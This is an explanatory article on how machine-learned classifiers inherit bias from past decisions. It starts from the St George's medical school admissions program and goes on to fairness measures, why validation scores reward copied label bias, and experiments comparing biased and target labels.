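# Inherited bias in machine-learned classifiers: why validation rewards it and how auditors can test for discrimination

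## What does it mean for a classifier to inherit bias?

A classifier is a program that assigns a case, such as a job application, to a category or gives it a score. Lenders, employers and universities use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place. Most modern classifiers learn their rules from records of past cases. If prejudice shaped those records, the learned rules can reproduce it. When that happens, the classifier has inherited a bias. The problem is older than the current wave of machine learning. It occurred at a London medical school around 1980, in a program simple enough that outsiders could later see how it worked.

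### The St George's admissions program

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors who read the forms, thought a computcould take over the reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program to imitate them. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped a program would hold every applicant to the same standard.

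*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its output had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. (IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95% of the time, which is a slightly different quantity.) By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and marked candidates down on that basis. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost 3 on average because of their sex. Lowry and Macpherson write that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

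Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out by chance in November 1986. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls passing an open door while an administrator was entering applications. At Collier's request, the administrator entered one candidate as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When the administrator entered the same candidate as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and the first version of the candidate would get an interview while the second would not. The 18-point gap is the sum of the two penalties, 15 and 3. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. The commission published its findings in February 1988. In Hansard (1988), the record of debates in Parliament, a minister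 confirms that the school accepted the allegations as proven.

Franglen adjusted his program by hand, so it was not machine learning, but the logic is the same. He took past decisions as the right answers and changed the rule until its output matched them, and the school then took the close match as proof that the rule worked. A learning algorithm automates the adjustment and can tune far more numbers than a person could, which makes the resulting rule harder to read. An internal review at St George's noticed that name and birthplace affected the score. Franglen replied, according to IEEE Spectrum, that those rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Lowry and Macpherson likewise wrote, accurately, that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" what the selection system already contained, which is a fair definition of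 inherited bias.

### Labels, features and proxies

Developers train a classifier on examples. Each example pairs features, which are facts about the case such as exam grades or a surname, with a label, which is the answer on record for that case. At St George's, the observed label was the panel's grading. The target label, the answer the school should have wanted, was something like whether the applicant would make a good doctor. No one had recorded that, and a program can only match labels that someone has recorded.

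Developers usually validate a classifier by scoring it on held-out data, which are records kept out of training. The 1979 trial, in which the program and the panel both graded that year's applicants, came close to this. The applicants were not strictly held out if Franglen was still using them to modify the program, which the editorial's wording allows. Either way, the program was scored on how closely it matched the panel, so it would have scored worse if it had treated foreign names more fairly than the panel did.

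How biased a classifier is also depends on the standard it is compared with. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes statistical bias as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which evens out on average. Franglen's program had little bias relative to the panel's gradings but a great deal relative to merit, because the gradings themselves were off in a consistent direction for women and people with foreign names.

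The law forbids discrimination based on protected attributes such as race and sex. The list of attributes varies by law. In the table of US statutes in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, for example, marital status appears under credit but not under employment. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as surname and birthplace did for ethnicity. ("Proxy" can also mean a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest, as the panel's grading was used for merit.) Franglen included his proxies deliberately, but a learning algorithm can pick up proxies that nobody chose. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female when the chapter was written. One visit reveals little about a person's gender, but a browsing history with many such weak signals reveals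 a lot. Deleting the protected attribute from the data therefore often achieves very little, since training can produce an equivalent rule from the other features.

British medical admissions are a real example. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to study medicine, across all 28 UK medical schools. After allowing for qualifications and some other predictors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to win a place, and having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin itself did. The study took this as a sign of direct discrimination, presumably because selectors could see the name on the form. A classifier trained on those decisions could have learned the same pattern from surnames, even if the data had no ethnicity column.

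Removing every proxy for a protected attribute is not an easy solution, because many proxies are also relevant to the decision. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that there is no obvious way to determine how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected attribute to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

### Four ways bias enters the data

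St George's is a case of label bias, a systematic gap between observed and target labels that differs between groups. The applicants were all in the records, and the forms may have described them accurately, but the labels were wrong.

Selection bias distorts which people or outcomes enter the data. Suppose Franglen had used marks in the final medical exams, which sound more objective, instead of the panel's gradings. Only admitted students sit those exams, so the data would have excluded the people the panel wrongly turned away. The women and minority students who got in had met a higher standard, so their marks might have been unusually good, and the distortion could even have favoured their groups.

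A measurement can also be less accurate for one group than for another. The body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, is a rough indicator of health risks such as diabetes. *Classification* notes that it tends to overstate the risk for taller people because of how the formula scales. A group that is taller on average will therefore get more false alarms, even if no one is prejudiced.

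Lastly, the training data may contain too few examples of a group. *How big data is unfair* argues that machine learning could be unfair even with unbiased training data, because a classifier generally improves with more examples and a small group supplies fewer. Schwartz and colleagues make the same point about programs that guess gender from faces, which are less accurate for groups that the training data represents poorly. An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem. If a classifier is always right about 95% of the population and right only half the time about the other 5%, its overall accuracy is still 97.5%.

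The remedy depends on which of these problems is present. More data of the same kind will help a group with too few examples, but it won't correct label bias. Ten times as many gradings from the St George's panel would only have measured the panel's preferences more precisely.

### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), the textbook that contains *Classification*, reduces them to essentially three. An invented school with two groups of applicants shows how they work.

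| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| All selected | 50 | 32 |

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate for every group, which is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. Here the rates are 50% and 32%, so the school does not meet this requirement.

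Equalized odds requires two rates to match across groups. The true-positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the school selects, is 80% in both groups (40 of 50, and 16 of 20). The false-positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, is 20% in both (10 of 50, and 16 of 80), so the school satisfies equalized odds.

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. For example, of the people in each group who score 70%, 70% should turn out to be qualified. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is that a "yes" is equally reliable in both groups, and so is a "no". In the table, 80% of the selected applicants in group A are qualified but only 50% of those in group B are, so the school fails this test.

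The result is mixed because the two groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. When base rates differ, the three measures generally cannot all hold. If a group has base rate p, true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR, its selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), and the share of selected people who are qualified is TPR × p divided by that sum. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but a different p, both quantities will normally differ too. The school could reach demographic parity by selecting 18 more people from group B, but only 4 qualified applicants remain there, so at least 14 of the 18 would be unqualified and the group's false-positive rate would rise from 20% to 37.5% or more. *Classification* proves the conflict for each pair of measures. There are narrow exceptions. For example, a classifier that never errs satisfies both equalized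 odds and calibration, though it still fails demographic parity.

Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and every measure has weaknesses. The chapter describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but it hires more unqualified people from the second group, and their poor results become part of that group's record. The weakness of calibration is that ordinary training tends to produce it anyway, at least roughly, whenever the features reveal group membership, so a developer who reports it may have done nothing special about fairness.

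Equalized odds and calibration also depend on the label. The table assumes that we know who is qualified, but an auditor who has only the observed labels does not. If Franglen's program had matched the panel's gradings perfectly, its true-positive rate against those gradings would have been 100% and its false-positive rate zero for every group. It would have passed both tests while still penalizing women and foreign names.

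### Disparity and discrimination

A gap in any of these rates is a statistical disparity, but whether it amounts to discrimination is a legal question. US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more, without adequate justification. British law makes a roughly similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and in the answer recorded in Hansard, the minister named both as breaches of the Race Relations Act 1976.

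Computer scientists have borrowed these terms loosely. Xiang and Raji (2019) argue that technical definitions of fairness often misrepresent the legal concepts they are supposedly based on. For instance, the technical literature sometimes uses "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity. In law, an unequal selection rate is closer to initial evidence, which can be rebutted. Schwartz and colleagues quote a US guideline under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate in the table is 64% of group A's, so the invented school would need to explain the difference. It might succeed if its measure of "qualified" held up to scrutiny.

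Discrimination can also go unnoticed when the overall numbers look good. Judged only by its student body, St George's had a better record than most schools. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* how that was possible. 37% of the non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Clearing is the late round in which British universities fill leftover places once exam results are out. It seems that many of these non-Caucasian students had good enough grades all along, and that the exam results made up for some of the program's discrimination.

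The program was a fairly plain case of disparate treatment, since it deducted points for sex and for inferred ethnicity. A learned model with no such rule is harder to categorize. It may reproduce the selectors' prejudice through dozens of ordinary features without the people who run it intending to discriminate. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, discussed the editorial's "merely reflecting" remark in connection with Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) and thought the remark should alarm anyone concerned about the divide between the two doctrines. Barocas and Selbst argue that in some settings nobody will be able to separate the legitimate criteria from the forbidden ones, because the legitimate criteria encode the forbidden ones. Claims of intent have still reached court when a model had no explicit penalties. According to *Resetting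 Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, the US government alleged intentional discrimination in its 2022 suit against Meta, whose algorithms disproportionately showed housing advertisements for majority-Black areas to Black users and those for majority-white areas to white users.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) observe in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that human decisions are so ambiguous that the legal system often struggles to establish whether anyone has discriminated. Collier had suspected for some time that selection at St George's was unfair, but four letters to the dean had produced only one reply, which did not address the question. Changing two entries on a screen settled it in minutes. Nobody could have run the same test on the selection panel, because its members would have remembered the candidate.

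## Why does a validation score reward a copied bias?

Developers keep some records out of training so that they can catch a model that has memorized random errors. Suppose St George's had trained a classifier on its panel's gradings, and a clerk had mistyped a few of them. A classifier that learned the typing errors would do worse on held-out records, because the clerk's mistakes there would have fallen on different applicants. The panel's prejudice, however, affected every batch of records, including any that the school might have set aside for testing. A classifier that had learned the prejudice would therefore predict the held-out gradings better than one that had not.

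This argument does not depend on how the classifier works, and a few lines of algebra make it exact.

### What held-out error measures

Squared error is a common measure of how far a score lies from the recorded answer. Let x stand for an applicant's features, y for the observed label (1 for qualified, 0 for unqualified) and s(x) for the model's score, a number between 0 and 1. Let q(x) be the observed-label probability, meaning the share of applicants with features x whom the records list as qualified. The gap between score and label splits into two parts:

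s(x) − y = (s(x) − q(x)) + (q(x) − y)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(s(x) − q(x))(q(x) − y). Among applicants with the same features, y averages q(x) by definition, so the cross term averages zero and drops out. That leaves:

average of (s(x) − y)² = average of (s(x) − q(x))² + average of q(x)(1 − q(x))

The last term is noise that arises because applicants with identical features sometimes have different labels. No model can reduce it, since it does not depend on the score s(x). The other term is the mean squared distance between the model's score and the observed-label probability q(x). It reaches zero only when s(x) equals q(x) for every kind of applicant. The score that minimizes the error is therefore q(x), whether it reflects merit or prejudice. The same score minimizes log loss, which developers use to train most neural-network classifiers. A larger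 held-out set gives a more precise estimate of the error but does not change which score minimizes it.

The target label has not come into the formula at all. To bring it in, let p(x) be the share of applicants with features x who are in fact qualified. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, set the problem up in this way, with a true label function that nobody observes and a biased one that generates the data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, derive a simple link between the two. Suppose the records list a fraction u of a group's qualified members as unqualified, and a fraction v of its unqualified members as qualified, and that these fractions depend on nothing but the group. Then, within that group:

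q(x) = (1 − u) × p(x) + v × (1 − p(x))

A model that outputs the true value, p(x), incurs a penalty on held-out data equal to the average of (p(x) − q(x))². If the errors run only against the group, so that v is zero, the penalty for each kind of applicant is u² × p(x)². It is largest for the most clearly qualified applicants, because the records misdescribe them most.

*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proves that as a model's excess risk falls, its score violates the fairness measures demographic parity and equalized odds more strongly. Excess risk is the model's error above the lowest achievable level, which for squared error is the distance term in the formula above. If prejudice created the gap between two groups in the records, improving the validation score brings the model closer to that gap.

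Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no decisions that match the label. It is highest when the decision is "yes" wherever q(x) is above one half and "no" elsewhere, so it rewards a copied bias only where the bias has pushed q(x) across one half. There, the decision can be harsher than the records were.

### An example with two groups

A hypothetical applicant pool has 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. Half of each group is qualified, and the features clearly distinguish who is. The records are correct for group A, but they list 30 of the 50 qualified members of group B (60%) as unqualified. Held-out records from the same source contain the same errors at the same rate. Three models all score group A and the unqualified members of group B correctly, and differ only in the score they give to qualified members of group B.

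| | Correct model | Rejects all of B | Copies the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for qualified members of B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Distance from observed-label probability | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Held-out squared error | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Held-out accuracy | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy against target labels | 100% | 75% | 75% |

On held-out data, the correct model comes last by both measures. It makes 30 apparent mistakes, all of them qualified people who are labelled incorrectly in the records. The model that rejects all of group B makes only 20, the qualified people who are labelled correctly. The model that copies the records has the lowest possible squared error. If a developer turns its scores into decisions with a cut-off at one half, this model also rejects everyone in group B, including the 20 people whom the original selectors accepted.

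Measuring equalized odds on the same records would not help. The records list 80 members of group B as unqualified, and the correct model accepts 30 of them, an apparent false-positive rate of 37.5%. Its rate in group A is zero, so a developer would conclude that the model was too generous to group B. Demographic parity does better here because it ignores the labels. The correct model satisfies it by selecting half of each group.

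With a milder bias, accuracy favours the correct model. If the records misdescribed 40% of the qualified members of group B, the correct model would be 90% accurate on held-out data, and the model that rejects all of B would be only 85% accurate. Squared error would still favour a model that copies the bias, giving qualified members of group B a score of 0.6 and those in group A a score of 1. If the school ranked people by these scores and filled 50 places from the top of the list, it would give them all to group A.

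### Experiments with two sets of labels

An experiment can test this only if it has both observed and target labels for the same people. Researchers have obtained both by deliberately corrupting good labels, or by collecting a second, worse set of labels for cases whose outcomes they already knew.

In an early test that corrupted labels on purpose, Jiang and Nachum used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2. A classifier trained on the true labels identified 97.85% of the test images correctly, while one trained on the corrupted labels identified 88.18%. Their correction, which gives some training examples more weight than others, raised the figure to 96.16%, but it relied on knowing that 2s should make up 10% of the answers.

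The digit test shows a model inheriting a bias but not validation rewarding one, because Jiang and Nachum scored every model on the true labels. Even accuracy on corrupted labels would have favoured the right answers in this case. An image of a 7 still had the label 7 four times out of five, so 7 remained the best guess. A classifier that read every digit correctly would have matched about 82% of similarly corrupted test labels, and no classifier could have matched more on average. The loss of almost ten points came from imperfect learning.

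School results provide a more realistic case. In 2023, Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders published a dataset in which people had guessed how real students did at school, so each student has both a human guess and an actual result. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used this dataset of 856 students to compare ten methods for making classifiers fairer. They trained every model on the guesses, then scored it on students it had not seen, once against the guesses and once against the results.

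As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when scored against the guesses but rose when scored against the actual results. The ranking of the methods also changed. Those that had looked better on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a team choosing a method by ordinary validation would have tended to choose badly. The evidence is somewhat limited, because the dataset is small and Defrance and colleagues accept that some bias probably persists in the actual results. People who guess grades also make many errors unrelated to sex or family background, so bias does not explain all of the difference between the two sets of labels.

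Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They began with real student records in which men and women passed at nearly the same rate, and treated those records as fair. One dataset covers 649 students taking a Portuguese course. Two more come from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, and cover 7,040 students on a science and technology course and 7,632 on a social science course. The Portuguese course had the largest gap in pass rates between the sexes, at 5.7 percentage points. They made a fourth dataset by removing some of the girls who had passed that course until the gap was zero.

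They then added label bias of a known size by deducting a penalty from male students' numerical results, adding a little random noise and recalculating who had passed. The penalty was half the range of results multiplied by the bias intensity. If grades ran from 0 to 20, for example, an intensity of 0.3 would lower every male student's grade by 3 points. The researchers raised the intensity in steps, trained three types of model on the altered records and applied eight methods for reducing bias. They divided the records into ten parts and tested on each in turn, keeping the altered and original versions of each part so they could score the same model on both.

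Which methods appeared to work often depended on which labels were used to score them. On the science and technology course, the two methods that scored best on the original labels were versions of reject option classification, which changes a model's least confident decisions from "fail" to "pass" for the disadvantaged group and from "pass" to "fail" for the other. On the altered labels, both versions seemed to make the model less accurate and less fair. Three other methods, one of which just removed sex from the data, scored well on the altered labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones. Legast and colleagues conclude that a model that does well on fair data must do badly on test data with label bias, at least on measures that compare decisions with labels.

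Measures that use only the model's decisions, such as demographic parity, gave the same reading on both versions of the test data, but equalized odds did not. To explain the difference, Legast and colleagues quote a distinction drawn in 2020 by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who call a measure "bias preserving" if a classifier with zero error always satisfies it while "replicating bias present in the data". This is the strongest version of the claim that matching the data means copying its bias, and it applies to a classifier that matches every label. Real classifiers make errors, and which biases they can avoid copying is a separate question.

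How easily a developer could detect the penalty also depended on the size of the penalized group. Men were 82% of the science and technology students but under 12% of the social science students. Among the social science students, the penalty barely changed overall accuracy, even when checked against the original labels, but measures that compared the sexes showed the harm.

A weakness of the experiment is that its design favors methods that even out pass rates. Legast and colleagues chose records with nearly equal pass rates and then penalized one sex, so any such method was likely to move a model back towards the original labels. They state their assumption that the original records were fair, and the comparison between the two sets of labels holds even if those records were not perfectly fair. But the results provide little evidence about a population in which the groups really do differ.

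Selection bias had different effects. The team deleted records in three ways: at random from one group, mostly from the weaker members of one group, or from the successful members of one group and the unsuccessful members of the other. Random deletion did little beyond shrinking the dataset. Unless they were extreme, the other two kinds of deletion did little harm to models with plenty of data and informative features, but they distorted the test for discrimination. When successful men and unsuccessful women had been deleted, a fair model selected men at a lower rate from the remaining records and so appeared to discriminate against them. A model with equal selection rates on those records was biased against women.

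Favier and colleagues suggest that selection bias may have contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. To choose whom to investigate, the administration used a model whose training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were more willing to report foreigners, fraud by Dutch nationals would be missing from the records and from any portion held out for validation.

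### The dispute over fairness and accuracy

Many studies of fair classifiers report that accuracy falls as fairness rises, which researchers call the fairness-accuracy trade-off. Jiang and Nachum's results on ordinary datasets are typical. In predicting which of 1,994 communities had high crime rates, they required equal rates of positive predictions for groups they defined by racial make-up. This correction reduced the violation of that requirement from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. On a bank's marketing data, the same correction raised the error rate only from 9.4% to 9.6%.

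The paper calls such results reasonable trade-offs. But its method assumes that the recorded labels are biased, and outside the digit test, the paper counts errors against those same labels. Some of the extra errors may be corrections, and the error rate alone cannot show how many.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan criticized this practice as a "modeling-evaluating dualism", in which researchers take label bias seriously when they design a model but forget about it when they test one. They simulated records in which the label did not depend on group membership, added controlled amounts of label and selection bias, and trained models on the result. When tested on the unbiased labels, models trained with a fairness requirement could be more accurate than models trained without one. Wick and colleagues concluded that fairness can often improve accuracy when the evaluation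 accounts for the bias.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that every experiment used synthetic data and the proposed training method assumed access to unlabelled data that was already fair. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its ideas. According to its summary of the reviews, the reviewers remained dissatisfied with the execution, though one said the paper had already changed how they thought about parts of the subject. The later experiments on school and university records answer much of the complaint about synthetic data.

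Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, go further and argue that the trade-off makes little sense when the labels are biased. If accuracy means agreement with unfair decisions, then a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a trade-off between fairness and unfairness, which they call tautological. They add that for people whom the records have wronged, sometimes "misclassification is in fact the correct thing to do". The correct model's 30 apparent mistakes in the two-group example are such cases.

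A fairer model may only match the accuracy of an unconstrained one when both are tested on better labels. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) simulated decision-makers who wanted to pick people with potential but could observe only university grades. A fairer selection rule scored lower than an unconstrained one when judged on grades, but about the same when judged on potential.

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a different cause. It assumes that the labels are correct but that the features describe one group less clearly than the other. In its numerical example, half of the applicants in each group are qualified, and all of them take an exam scored on an arbitrary scale. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Qualified applicants average 4 in both groups. Unqualified applicants average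 0 in the privileged group but 1 in the unprivileged group, so the exam separates qualified from unqualified applicants less well in the unprivileged group.

The most accurate pass mark for each group is midway between the average scores of its qualified and unqualified applicants, which is 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group. With those marks, 2.3% of qualified applicants fail in the privileged group and 6.7% fail in the unprivileged group. Lowering the unprivileged group's mark to 2 makes those rates equal but raises the share of its unqualified applicants who pass from 6.7% to 15.9%, so accuracy for that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%. Dutta and colleagues then imagine better data, in which unqualified applicants in the unprivileged group average 0, as they do in the privileged group. With that data, the fair mark of 2 is also the most accurate, and the exam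 classifies 97.7% of the unprivileged group correctly.

Dutta and colleagues prove that imaginary data of this kind always exists, so fairness and accuracy don't have to conflict in principle. The theorem gives limited guidance in practice, though. As they acknowledge, more than one set of ideal data can fit the same records. And because the labels in this example are correct, the additional unqualified people who pass are real errors, whatever would have happened under a better exam. They suggest collecting more information. In their example, a second and weaker test for the unprivileged group would reduce its lowest achievable error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

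The trade-off can also persist when the labels are thought to be unbiased. Defrance and colleagues ran their ten methods on US census data, which they regard as free of label bias though not of other biases. In a task about public health insurance, a plain model was 78.8% accurate. They then required the selection rate of every group by sex, age or race to stay within 10% of the average. The best method under that limit was 77.5% accurate. If they are right that the data are free of label bias, biased labels cannot explain this small loss. When the outcome really is more common in some groups than in others, equal selection rates will reduce accuracy somewhat even against perfect labels. The case against the trade-off is strongest for label bias, and for fairness measures that the target labels would themselves satisfy.

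### Choosing a model without target labels

The main practical objection is that target labels are seldom available. Defrance and colleagues say that datasets with both kinds of label are rare and often small, and Legast and colleagues accept that nobody can obtain a perfect record of a fair world. A second measure is occasionally available, as it was for a US health-care algorithm whose designers had used the cost of treatment as a proxy for illness. But St George's could not have found out which of its rejected applicants would have made good doctors.

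A developer can't solve the problem by preferring models with low validation scores, because some models score low for making real errors. In the two-group example, the correct model scores 85% on held-out data. A model that classifies group A correctly but classifies each member of group B by coin toss scores about 75%. Legast and colleagues looked for a way to infer performance on fair data from performance on biased data and did not find a reliable one.

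A developer can replace the missing labels with an assumption. Favier and colleagues analyse two common ones. The first is that every group has the same share of qualified members, and the second is that people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. If either assumption held, the biased data would show signs of it, so a developer can sometimes rule one out. Each also suits some kinds of bias better than others. Favier and colleagues warn that a method has to change the labels of the right people, not just correct the overall numbers. For example, a school could equalize its selection rates by admitting 50 unqualified members of group B.

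Biased records can still be useful when the developer also has a correct assumption. Suppose the developer in the two-group example knows that half of each group is qualified, and considers only models that select that many. The correct model then has the highest held-out accuracy, 85%, while the model that selects the 50 unqualified members of group B instead of the qualified ones scores 65%. The biased records contain information about who in group B is better qualified, and the developer knows from the assumption how many to select. This is roughly why a fairness requirement could improve accuracy in Wick and colleagues' simulations, where the label really was independent of the group.

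However, the same records could also arise if the labels were accurate and only 20 members of group B were qualified. The features would pick out 50 promising members of the group, but 30 of them would be unqualified. Every validation score would be the same as before. A developer who insisted on selecting half of group B would admit those 30 unqualified people, and the model that rejects the whole group would be more accurate, at 90% compared with 85%.

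## Must a network that matches the data reproduce every bias in it?

A model gets the best possible validation score by copying the records exactly, including their bias. Trained networks rarely reach that score, and one that falls slightly short may be more or less fair than its data. How far its treatment of a group can depart from the data depends mainly on the group's size.

### How tightly a good score binds the model

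Suppose a model's squared error exceeds the lowest achievable level by a small amount e. By the decomposition in the previous section, e is the average of (s(x) − q(x))² over the whole population. Now take a group that makes up a share g of that population. Even if all the excess error fell on this group, the average squared distance within it would be only e/g. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so:

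distance between the group's mean score and its recorded rate ≤ √(e/g)

The recorded rate is the share of the group that the records list as qualified. For e = 0.001, the limits are:

| Group's share of the population | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.32 |

In the two-group example, half of group B is qualified, but the records list only 20% as qualified. A model with an excess error of 0.001 must give group B a mean score between about 0.155 and 0.245, so it has to reproduce most of the bias. If group B were only 1% of the applicants, raising every member's score by 0.3 would bring the group's mean up to the true rate and increase the squared error by just 0.0009.

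The same freedom can hurt a small group. Lowering every score by 0.10 in a group that makes up a tenth of the population raises the expected squared error by exactly 0.001, so a model can add a ten-point penalty that isn't in the data and still validate well. The developer might not notice the increase. If the records list about half of each kind of applicant in that group as qualified, the developer needs roughly 4,000 held-out records before a difference of 0.001 exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

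Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. For squared error their bound is twice as wide, 2√(e/g), but it applies to a stricter quantity, the calibration gap, which compares scores with recorded rates at each score level and not just on average. They measure e relative to the best score that could use group membership as well as the other features, and the simpler bound above requires e to be measured the same way. If the features don't help predict group membership, no model can match the two groups' recorded rates separately, and e stays large however long the developer trains.

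### When biased records still give the right decision

Accuracy constrains a model differently, because it depends only on whether the model puts each case's probability above or below one half. In the two-group example, the correct model is the most accurate on the records if they mislabel 40% of group B's qualified members, but not if they mislabel 60%. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out where the correct model stops being the most accurate when the features are imperfect.

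They assume that the best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about a fraction η of people, spread evenly. The records then list a fraction u of group B's qualified members, chosen at random, as unqualified. Of the members of group B whom the best rule accepts, a fraction 1 − η are qualified, and the records still show (1 − η)(1 − u) as qualified. Accepting them remains the most accurate decision as long as:

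(1 − η)(1 − u) > 1/2

| Share of people the best rule gets wrong (η) | Mislabelling of qualified B members at which the rule fails (u) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 16.7% | 40% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |

Beyond the limit, the most accurate rule rejects all of group B. If the best rule is wrong about one person in six, mislabelling 39% of the group's qualified members changes no decisions, but mislabelling 41% causes every member to be rejected.

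The jump is that abrupt because everyone the best rule accepts has the same chance of being qualified. Real applicants' chances vary. If a group B applicant's true chance is p(x), their chance of being recorded as qualified is (1 − u) × p(x), and the rule that is most accurate on those records accepts them only when p(x) exceeds 1/2 divided by (1 − u). With 40% mislabelling, that threshold is 83%, compared with 50% for group A. The rule still accepts strong candidates from group B but rejects those whose chances are between 50% and 83%.

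The decisions also stay correct only if the cut-off is near one half. A lender might approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 90%. If its records wrongly showed more than 10% of a group's good borrowers as defaulters, the scores that best fit those records would disqualify even members who were certain to repay. When applicants are ranked for a fixed number of places, as in the previous section, any amount of bias in the records can change who gets a place.

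A developer can sometimes recover the correct rule by adding a constraint, even when mislabelling exceeds the limit. Blum and Stangl use equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that compares only true-positive rates. Since the records mislabel qualified members of group B at random, those still listed as qualified are a random sample of its qualified members, and the correct rule accepts the same share of them as it does in group A. Under this constraint, a model that rejected all of group B would have to reject all of group A too, which would usually lose far more accuracy than it gained. If group B is no more than a quarter of the population and η is below one third, the correct rule is the most accurate on the records among models that meet the constraint, for any amount of mislabelling short of 100%. Full equalized odds fails here because of the apparent false positives described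 in the previous section.

This result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the errors being random. A selection panel may well be harshest on borderline candidates, or on those with the most foreign-sounding names. The members still listed as qualified would then be an unrepresentative sample, and matching the true-positive rates on them would not recover the correct rule.

### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

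Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces two different models. Training typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much the seed alone can matter.

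Researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters, and adapted each copy 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to a person described by profession, and in which the rest of the sentence settled the answer. For each model, they measured how far the pronoun's gender shifted its predictions for each profession, and correlated these shifts with the percentage of US workers in that profession who are women. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a model did not need the stereotype to do well.

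BERT is tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about today's networks from the exact range, but the explanation is more general. Sentences that test a stereotype this cleanly are presumably rare in ordinary held-out data, so they act like a group with a very small share g, and validation hardly constrains what a model does with them. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They distinguish it from a structural conflict, in which a model must rely on the undesirable pattern to get the best held-out score. Label bias of the St George's kind is a structural conflict, and changing the seed cannot remove it.

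In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the title phrase to mean that equally accurate models can differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. They prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible accuracy, provided that no case is equally likely to have either outcome. But they argue that real models are too far from that accuracy for this convergence to matter much, and that more complex models can differ more from one another because they are more sensitive to random choices in training.

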